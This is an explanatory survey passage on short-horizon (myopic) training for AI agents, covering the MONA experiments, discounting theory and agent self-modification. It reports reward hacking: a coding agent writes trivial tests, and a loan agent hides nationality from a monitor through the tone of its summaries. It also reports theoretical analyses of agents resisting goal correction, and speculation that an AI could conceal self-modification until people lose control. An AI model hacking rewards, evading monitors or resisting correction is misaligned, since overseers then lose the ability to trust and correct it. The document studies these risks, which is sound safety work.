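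Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant has 10 points left and plans for only one more reply:

| Reply | Possible results | Expected reward in full | Expected reward if no loss exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
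| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

A short horizon and a small budget are dangerous together because they lead the assistant to give the extreme answer when the principal would prefer the moderate one. With a large enough budget, the assistant counts every loss in full and chooses the moderate answer too.

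Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a gamble. Each model started with $1 and could take a guaranteed $1 per round or flip a coin to win or lose $10, and the game ended if its money ran out. With three rounds to play, flipping the coin first gives an expected final sum of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. In this game, the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the coin when told to think as long as they needed but took the dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning took the dollar. With ten rounds to play, all five models took the dollar. This was an informal test of 2025 models, not a statistical study, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more willing to exploit a short horizon.

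Lengthening the horizon removes the incentive to gamble, but it also weakens the protection a short horizon is supposed to give against deception and power-seeking. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user would not help, because the assistant already ignores any loss beyond its last 10 points. The principal would instead have to increase the reward for a safer reply. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral user would make the assistant ask for more detail.

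## The MONA experiments on training with a fixed short horizon

A short horizon removes an agent's incentive to make useful long-term plans as well as harmful ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful plans with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which the foresight comes from an overseer. Training reinforces an action based on its immediate reward and how useful the overseer expects it to be later, but not on what actually happens afterward.

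MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through an undesired strategy that combines at least two steps. Suppose the owner of the grocery asks the stock agent to write next month's sales targets and later rewards it for meeting them. The agent could write targets that any shop would meet and then make little effort. The strategy needs both steps, because writing easy targets earns no reward by itself, and an agent that made little effort would miss proper targets. An owner who noticed this could change the reward, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody would notice.

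### Three training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on all the rewards that follow it in the episode:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T

R₁ is the reward for the current action and T is the number of steps left, so the optimization horizon is the rest of the episode. Shortening it to one step leaves only R₁, which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA adds a second term:

R₁ + A₁

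A₁ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The €495 that the shop's owner credited to the stock agent for the freezer's future earnings would be an example. An agent with γ = 0.99 would account for those earnings without the owner's forecast, but a MONA agent buys the freezer only if the owner foresees them.

Between the two lies M-step myopia, which credits an action with the next M rewards and uses approval for everything beyond them:

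R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹R_M + A_M

MONA is the case M = 1, and ordinary training is the case where M covers the whole episode. Unlike discounting alone, M-step myopia can count nearby rewards almost in full and then cut off. When M is above 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can still affect a choice indirectly. With M = 2, tonight's order gets credit for tomorrow's reward, which depends on tomorrow's order, and the agent learned to choose that order partly from the following day's reward. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they think it is probably less dangerous than training on the later reward directly.

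How well a one-step agent performs depends on whose future reward the approval forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent matches the best far-sighted agent if the approval exactly equals the future reward the best policy would receive. If the approval equals the future reward a human expert would receive, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can take the expert's action or a better one.

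### What the incentive theorem covers

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, is about what an agent could gain by influencing. The researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that its training counts. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward in the episode, but under MONA they run only through the action's immediate result, its reward and the approval. The stock agent would therefore have no reason to write easy sales targets unless the owner preferred them.

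The theorem does not rule out hacks that need only one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in their blog post about the method, also titled *MONA*, that a coding agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This did not increase the agent's reward overall, because the reward included a penalty for long programs.

The stock agent could still gain approval by misleading the owner tonight. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its actions before the overseer judges them can make such hacks more likely.

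The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from what a model learns to value. The blog post acknowledges that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. It traces this concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's arguments against myopic training.

An agent can also begin a multi-step hack by luck, if the first step happens to earn a high immediate reward. Short-sighted choices sometimes turn out well in the long run. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon excludes any particular class of hacks. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less likely and less dangerous than searching for one.

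### Writing tests that are easy to pass

To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two ways with identical rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for the last step also reinforces the earlier step, whereas under MONA each reward reinforces only its own step.

In the coding task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. Another copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. This score counts ten times as much as the test score, so an agent that considers both steps has good reason to write trivial tests.

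After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests but lower on a separate set of good tests they had never seen. Both kinds of agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

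The model was too good at these problems to improve with training, so the researchers first weakened it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly changed what it learned. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach this hack, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

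In the loan task, the model reads an application, summarizes it, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A second model, the monitor, penalizes any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the rewarded decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and the applicant's cash flow indicates that decision 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earns 1 and any other earns −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

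The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while the monitor found almost nothing, because the agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent called the teacher's debt ratio very low when the application listed the teacher as Welsh, but warned that the small margin needed careful consideration when an otherwise identical application listed the teacher as English. When the researchers switched only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

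The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which made tone the easier strategy to find.

The researchers also checked whether the hack needed two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an unchanged copy of the original model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the agent had only a small advantage over the copy, so the slanted tone worked on a reader with no special training. The advantage then grew, which suggests that the agent was learning to decode its own summaries.

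Ordinary training does not always produce a hack. In another test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several methods, including signaling their spending limits through their opening bids, but settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

### When approval depends on results

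The researchers then repeated the loan experiment with a different kind of approval. Training still reinforced only one step at a time, but a fixed copy of the model now read each summary and made a loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval, replacing a judgment of the summary itself. The agent again used the hack of conveying nationality through tone, and it earned approval because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

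A one-step horizon thus gives little protection if results enter through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the action is, if the agent continues | The agent misses good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
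| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward from a hack and not report that it is a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Most of the incentives of ordinary training return |
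| The real result of the agent's actions | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The MONA paper says the overseer's own forecast will probably be the right basis for approval in many cases. The stock agent's owner could approve the freezer after estimating what it will earn, but could not wait a year and then base the approval on the shop's accounts.

### Varying the horizon in the camera gridworld

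The coding and loan tasks have only two steps, so they cannot show what happens at intermediate horizons. The researchers tested these in Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

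Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Blocking the camera therefore always leads to a higher score. An agent that needed all 50 steps to get both boxes into the hole would score 1.50, while an agent that pushed in one box as intended would score less than 1.

The researchers simulated an overseer by calculating how much reward a well-behaved agent would go on to receive from each position, using a corrected reward that deducts a point for a second box. They used these values as perfect approval and added random errors of different sizes to represent less accurate overseers. They then calculated how the agent would act at optimization horizons from 1 step to 50.

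With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the one-step agent did worse, since random errors can hide the small differences in value between moves. Solving the task reliably then took a longer horizon, which made the actual reward for the box count too. Even with large errors, agents at some horizons could solve the task without learning to block the camera.

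Designers would struggle to find this safe range from the reward alone, because the reward keeps rising as the agent moves from the intended behavior to the hack. They would need to know how many steps a hack takes. The researchers tested this in a version with four partly transparent boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent used the hack. In real tasks, nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack will take, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

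Very noisy approval can also be worse than none. An agent without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval.

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it using MONA with perfect approval. The network switched to the intended behavior in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn it. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards and does not depend on keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

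### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In the gridworld, the researchers could calculate perfect approval because they already knew how the agent should behave. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this perfect approval with a learned overseer. Two simple statistical models estimated the probabilities that an action would lead to the intended behavior and to the hack, and the difference between these probabilities served as the approval.

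| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the hack | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Episodes with the intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published result but are not an independent test of it. The result for the learned overseer comes from Heath's own experiments, most of which were single runs. The agent trained with that overseer never hacked, but it also rarely did anything useful. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, this agent might have learned the task, the hack, or both, so the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

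### How large a step should be

MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest natural units such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. They advise designers to choose the largest step the overseer can judge accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A more capable agent can do more in one step, so it may need shorter steps. If the stock agent could submit a month of orders as one step, MONA would not protect against a hack the agent set up and completed within that month.

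Very small steps are also hard to judge, because a single click on a web page may have no obvious purpose. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah suggested that an agent working at a computer could take perhaps a hundred such clicks per step. A commenter worried that MONA would teach an agent to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah replied that he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens, which should prevent many simple mistakes. The overseer would still have to forecast everything after that.

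### The cost and where MONA stands

An overseer's forecast also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced it. In Go, missing such a move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When designers can't define success exactly, a strategy that nobody understands may instead exploit a mistake in the reward.

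The main alternative is to monitor the agent and penalize bad behavior. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. If ordinary training penalizes the agent whenever a scanner detects the ransomware, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not make the action look more useful to the overseer.

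*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, treats a limited planning horizon as one way to prevent reward hacking that people cannot detect. It compares this with designs that make an agent optimize less strongly in general, for example by accepting the first option that is good enough. Those designs reduce performance on every task, whereas short-horizon training need not reduce it within the horizon. The plan acknowledges that a crude version could leave an agent unable to plan for the long term, and it proposes an overseer's approval as a remedy. It argues that the overseer might even be able to guide an agent with superhuman abilities, since programmers can often recognize a valuable test they would not have thought to write. A very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, and the plan calls for more experiments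 on how much the method reduces performance.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first. By July 2026 the method was apparently still not in regular use at Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe monitoring tools their team helped put into Google's working systems, but present MONA only as an alternative strategy the team had explored.

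## Whether an agent would want to change its own horizon

In both MONA and Boxed Myopic AI, the designer sets the horizon. Suppose instead that the stock agent could choose each night how it will discount from the next day on. Its successor, meaning the same program at a later time, would then place orders using the new weights. Here, the agent "wants" a change only in the sense that the change would raise the discounted total it is maximizing that night. Whether any change would do so depends on the shape of its discounting.

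### Which plans last

The central result comes from economics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who plans the best way to consume a fixed stock of goods over a lifetime. He asked whether the person will keep to the plan if they can reconsider it at any time but learn nothing new.

Whether an agent would want to change its own horizon depends on whether it weights a future day by its date or by how far off it is. Someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is a birthday can give that day the same weight all year, but if they discount the day because it is far off, they will give it more weight as it approaches. Weights based on distance change every day, so yesterday's best plan may not be best today.

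Strotz proved that a person with distance-based weights is sure to keep to the plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion for each unit of delay, as it does with a constant γ. The best plan depends only on the ratios between weights, and a constant γ keeps those ratios fixed as time passes. At γ = 0.9, Wednesday counts 0.9 times as much as Tuesday, whether the agent is deciding on Monday or on Tuesday. The agent is therefore time-consistent, which means that a plan it judges best now will still look best later if it learns nothing new.

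Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They proved that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

An older agent may scale all the remaining weights by the same factor, but it may not change their proportions. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 this week and 0.99 next week fails this test, because the ratio between the weights on next Tuesday and next Wednesday changes when next week arrives.

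An agent's horizon can grow even if the relative weights it gives to rewards on different dates never change. For example, if the reward on day k always has weight 1/k², whatever the current day, the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated several kinds of discounting in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent could take 4 points at any step, or give them up for six steps to collect 1,000. Over 200 steps, the patient strategy earned 33,000 points and the impatient one 792. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent was impatient when γ was 0.4 or lower and patient when it was 0.6 or higher, and its actions always matched the plan it had made one step earlier.

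An agent with date-based weights also kept to its plans, but its behavior changed over time. It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one, and by the end it collected only the large one. An engineer who watched only the first 100 steps would have thought the agent was short-sighted.

Lamont and colleagues also tried eleven settings of hyperbolic discounting. At one of them, the agent never started on the large reward, although at every step it planned to do so after taking the small one once more.

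A rolling window can cause the same problem. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a one-time reward worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next one, it always plans to collect at the next step and never receives anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step. An agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date is also consistent, because the date doesn't move, so BoMAI is consistent within an episode. In the MONA experiments, the window for M-step myopia moves forward at every step, although the overseer's approval stands in for what comes after it.

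### Three agents and their successors

An agent at step 0 has a successor that will choose, at step 1, between an immediate reward and a larger one that arrives at step 3. The middle column describes an agent with present bias, which multiplies the value of any future reward by an extra 0.5.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9, extra factor of 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at step 1 and step 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1.8 | 1 and 3 |
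| Their values at step 0 | 0.5 and 0.375 | 0.45 and 0.656 | 0 and 0 |
| Their values at step 1 | 1 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.729 | 1 and 0 |
| What the agent prefers at step 0 | The early reward | The late reward | Neither |
| What its successor takes | The early reward | The early reward | The early reward |

All three successors behave alike, but the agents at step 0 have different reasons to interfere with them.

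The agent with γ = 0.5 has no reason to change its horizon. If it gave its successor γ = 0.9, the successor would value the late reward at 2.43 and wait for it. At the agent's current discount factor, the late reward is worth only 0.375, while the earlier one is worth 0.5. The agent would give up as much as 0.125 in discounted reward to keep its horizon as it is.

The present-biased agent would give up as much as 0.206 in reward to make its successor wait. It could block the early reward or change the successor's discounting. Raising γ alone would not be enough, since even at γ = 1 the successor would value the late reward at only 0.9. The agent has to weaken the extra factor. If it removes the factor entirely, the successor values the late reward at 1.458 and waits. The change lasts because the successor now has a constant γ of 0.9 and no reason to alter it.

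More generally, an agent wants its successor to weight the remaining dates in the same proportions as it does now. The present-biased agent gets this by making its successor more far-sighted. An agent with a rolling two-step window would make its successor more short-sighted. At the first step of the cashing-in example, it would want its successor to ignore everything after the second step, because such a successor would take the 2/3 instead of waiting again.

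An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent to changing its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter's condition fails here too, because the agent gives step 1 no weight and its successor gives it full weight, so the successor's weights can't be a multiple of the agent's. But the agent and its successor don't disagree, because the agent at step 0 has no preference about what happens later. It would install a successor with γ = 0.99 for an extra reward of 0.01 at step 0, and a penalty of 0.01 at that step would stop it.

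Someone could pay the stock agent at γ = 0 to change its horizon without intending to. A supplier might offer €1 off tonight's order to shops that install its planning software, and the software might set γ to 0.99 from tomorrow. The agent would accept because it counts only tonight's reward. A fully myopic agent can therefore become far-sighted by chance, and it would then have a reason to resist changing back.

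### Binding a successor or rewriting it

Strotz described two strategies for people who know they will abandon their plans. One is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, even at some loss. Strotz chose to have an annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although the faster payments could have earned interest. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Strotz thought that uncertainty about the future and a desire to keep options open stop people from precommitting more often.

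Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game in which each time step has its own player. In one example, the first player can take a reward worth 8 by its own weights or move on. Moving on could lead to a sequence it values at 9, but the second player has different weights and would choose one that the first values at only 5. The first player should therefore take the 8. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a set of choices from which no single player gains by deviating. But there may be several such sets, with different rewards. The agent with the two-step window has two, collecting its reward at odd steps or at even ones. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to build time-consistent agents.

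Someone other than the agent can also do the binding. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies whether a principal can steer an agent through all the essential tasks in a network by deleting a limited number of links. The agent discounts the future by an extra factor and quits when the work ahead doesn't seem worth the discounted reward. Deleting links changes only the agent's options, not its preferences.

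People can rarely edit their own preferences, but software might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that a highly capable AI could well start out time-inconsistent. In economics, a rational agent must rank all its options coherently and choose the one it ranks highest. This doesn't require a constant discount factor γ, and most other ways of discounting are time-inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy think inconsistency is likely if an AI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code or come from human examples. Their argument is weaker where designers write the discounting themselves, as they do for most reinforcement learners, and where the reward is money, because an agent that can borrow and lend freely at a fixed interest rate will discount money at that rate.

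Their example uses hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+t) for a reward t days away. On Tuesday, the agent will choose between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values these at 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

The agent could prevent this on Monday by changing its weights to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, the options would still be worth 8 and 10, as they were on Monday. Each new weight depends only on the date of the reward, so the weights pass Lattimore and Hutter's test.

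This repair also lengthens the horizon. Without it, the agent always gives a reward 30 days away about 3% of the weight of a reward today, but with it, that weight rises from about 3% on the first day to 77% after 100 days. The agent becomes steadily more far-sighted by enforcing the preferences it had on Monday, even though they looked short-sighted at the time.

A designer can remove the inconsistency without letting the agent edit itself. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains agents with general discount functions and lets the policy vary with time, so the plan that was best at the start stays best. The resulting agent reached high scores faster than a version based on Fedus and colleagues' method, which is not time-consistent.

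Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons an AI might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or the AI may value its present preferences for their own sake. It might find it easier to limit its successor's intelligence or information. The most worrying possibility is that it waits until people no longer control it, because an early change would reveal that it can rewrite itself. They reached these possibilities by reasoning and did not test them on any system.

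### Why a consistent agent keeps its discounting

Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a time-consistent agent will not change its discounting. The agent discounts by a constant γ between 0 and 1, and at each step it chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. It changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Another policy could be better by the agent's present weights only if it made a better choice at some later step. The agent's own policy already makes the best choice at every step, so no better policy exists. From this, Hibbard also concludes that the agent will not change its goals.

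Whether an agent would want to change its horizon depends on how it evaluates the change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues compare agents that can rewrite themselves in any way at any time. A "realistic" agent predicts how a change will affect its later actions and judges the results by its current goals. They prove that every later version of such an agent serves the original goals as well as the original agent would have. This holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options, whereas Hibbard had to assume that an agent changes itself only when the change is strictly better.

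A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. If it plays chess and discovers a command that replaces its goal with a constant score of 1, it uses the command and stops trying to win. If it could edit its discount factor γ, it would raise γ whenever it expected steady profits, like a selector that scores each γ by the discounted sum computed with that γ.

An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that a change will alter its later actions, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues assume that γ is above 0. This matters because, in their formulas, a realistic agent's concern for its successor is in a term multiplied by γ. At γ = 0 that term vanishes, and the agent is as indifferent as an ignorant one, even if it predicts the effects of the change perfectly.

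Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goals. Suppose the stock agent has γ = 0.99 and can buy the freezer tomorrow, but the owner plans to lower γ to 0.9 first. The successor would decline a purchase that the agent values tonight at €391, so the agent would give up nearly that much to prevent the change. If the agent instead has γ = 0.9 and the owner plans to raise it to 0.99, the successor would make a purchase that the agent values at −€49.50. In this example, the agent with the longer horizon has about eight times as much reason to resist.

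*The Veto Variable* (2026) infers from this and related work that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of the environment to shape. This conclusion goes further than the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which covers only changes an agent makes to itself.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This argument concerns what rationality forbids, not what a particular agent will do. An agent that maximizes a discounted sum will evaluate a change of goal like any other action and reject it if it would lower that sum. The argument has more force for systems such as language models, which may not maximize anything so precisely.

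### What impatient and imperfect agents can lose

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much such agents can lose in the worst case. One of their agents is impatient, meaning that it optimizes perfectly but uses a γ lower than the correct value, γ*. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can lose at most about

(2(γ*)ᵏ − 1) / (1 − γ*)

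where k is the number of steps after which the agent's own weights have fallen by half. The bound corresponds to a choice between a reward of 1 for each of the next k steps followed by nothing, and nothing for k steps followed by a reward of 1 at every step forever. The impatient agent values these equally and may pick the wrong one. For γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, k is about 6.6 and the loss can reach 87 out of a possible 100.

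The same bound applies whether or not the agent can modify itself. An impatient agent judges every change by its own γ, so it has no reason to install a successor that is worse by that standard. It has no reason to adopt γ* either, so a designer who sets γ too low can't expect the agent to correct the mistake.

Agents that optimize imperfectly are less stable. Suppose that an agent's choices always come within ε of the best possible discounted total. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step t, measured from that step onward, can be as large as

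ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the most it could possibly earn, 1/(1−γ). A future loss shrinks by a factor of γ for every step of delay, so a disaster far enough ahead looks like an acceptable error today. With ε at 0.01, the bound reaches a total loss after these numbers of steps:

| γ | Most the agent could earn | Step at which it could be losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

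A shorter horizon makes this kind of drift faster. An agent with γ = 0.5 may accept a change, such as giving its successor different goals or a different horizon, that ruins all its work from the ninth step on. The agent gives that loss almost no weight, but people who chose a low γ for mathematical convenience and still care about later results would suffer all of it.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and their model leaves out human correction. A longer horizon can also make errors in the agent's goals more harmful, because an error of ε can cause a loss of up to 2ε/(1−γ). With ε at 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99.

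### Why lookahead depth is different

A time-consistent agent has reason to protect its preference horizon from changes, including its own. It has no such reason to keep its lookahead depth fixed, because that depth affects how well it pursues its preferences but not what they are. Hibbard notes that an agent that won't change its discounting may still increase its computing resources. Everitt and colleagues likewise see no need to penalize all self-modification, since some changes save computing time and leave behavior essentially the same.

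Looking too few steps ahead can be costly, as the agent that never cashed in shows. Lattimore and Hutter give a limit on the damage. By the agent's initial weights, it loses no more than the total amount by which its weights change from each step to the next, plus the difference between its initial weights and those it uses once its first window has ended. For an agent with γ = 0.9 that ignores everything beyond a cutoff, the limit works out as follows, in units of the largest reward for one day:

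| Cutoff | Most the agent can lose by changing its plans |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.5 |
| 50 days | 0.1 |
| 100 days | 0.0005 |

If computing time is cheap, a stock agent with γ = 0.9 may therefore have good reason to extend its lookahead from 10 days to 50, but almost none to extend it from 50 to 100. If computing time becomes expensive, the agent has reason to shorten its lookahead again. At γ = 0, it gains nothing from looking past tonight, however cheap computing time is.

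## What happens to the safety arguments when the agent sets the horizon

An agent with a constant γ has no reason of its own to change how it weighs the future, but its horizon can still lengthen in four ways. A selector may choose a longer horizon because longer horizons score better. The agent may influence when its episode ends, do more in a single step, or leave work to something that outlasts it. This matters because the deception argument, the power argument and the proof for Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) all depend on the horizon staying as people set it.

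### Choosing the horizon by its results

Suppose the owner gives the stock agent a one-off job of clearing expired goods out of the stockroom. The job lasts at most 50 steps. The agent loses 0.01 points for each step and earns 1 point when the stock record shows that the goods are gone. If the agent does the job honestly, it takes 10 steps and earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points. It could instead spend 15 steps altering the record so that whatever it removes counts twice, and then clear the goods. This takes 25 steps and earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 points.

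| How many steps ahead the agent counts rewards | What it does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sees only costs and finishes nothing | −0.50 |
| 15 | Clears the goods honestly | 0.90 |
| 30 | Alters the record, then clears the goods | 1.75 |

A selector that compares total rewards chooses 30 steps, even if it works correctly and has no preference for tampering. An agent that discounts future rewards also tampers once γ exceeds about 0.96, an effective horizon of about 26 steps, and a selector with an undiscounted score will favor values above that. If the owner could score each horizon by the work actually done, the honest route would score higher, at 0.90 against 0.75. But an owner with such a score could have used it as the reward from the start.

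Whether the selector finds the long horizon depends on how it searches. A bandit that can pick 15 or 30 steps will try both and soon prefer 30. A method that adjusts the horizon one step at a time gets 0.90 at every setting from 10 to 24, so its results don't favor moving toward 25. This is not a reliable safeguard, because random variation could still move the horizon to 25, as could any small legitimate benefit from looking further ahead.

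### Outer loops that reward patience

The owner in this example could at least read the horizon and see that it had changed. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an agent can start acting to get later rewards even while its γ stays at 0.

The researchers were concerned about algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting readers' clicks better or by making the readers more predictable. If it counts only the current click, it has no incentive to change its readers. The researchers wanted to know whether that would remain true if they changed the training method but kept the same reward.

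In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that gives the next reward a weight γ above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, even though it will then average −0.5 per step and an agent that always cooperates would average 0.

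Agents trained in the ordinary way at γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second learning process that evaluates and adjusts the first. They used population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring agents and randomly changes the learning rates. Agents in large populations often cooperated, even though the rewards and γ stayed the same. Cooperation was more common when the population was larger or the intervals were shorter.

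Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that an outer loop that judges agents over several steps can credit cooperation with its delayed benefit. They tested this with a different outer loop, which added up the reward over each interval, and agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. The second explanation likely accounts for this result. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be high, and the outer loop copies it.

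The same correlation can mislead an agent that has no outer loop. The researchers trained a Q-learning agent, with γ = 0, which sometimes acted at random. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It had mostly cooperated just after cooperating and mostly defected just after defecting, so the two actions looked about equally good.

They also simulated a news site where readers became more interested in whatever topics the recommender showed them and returned more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but the readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted sooner. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. A test on a less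 accurate recommender could therefore have missed the problem.

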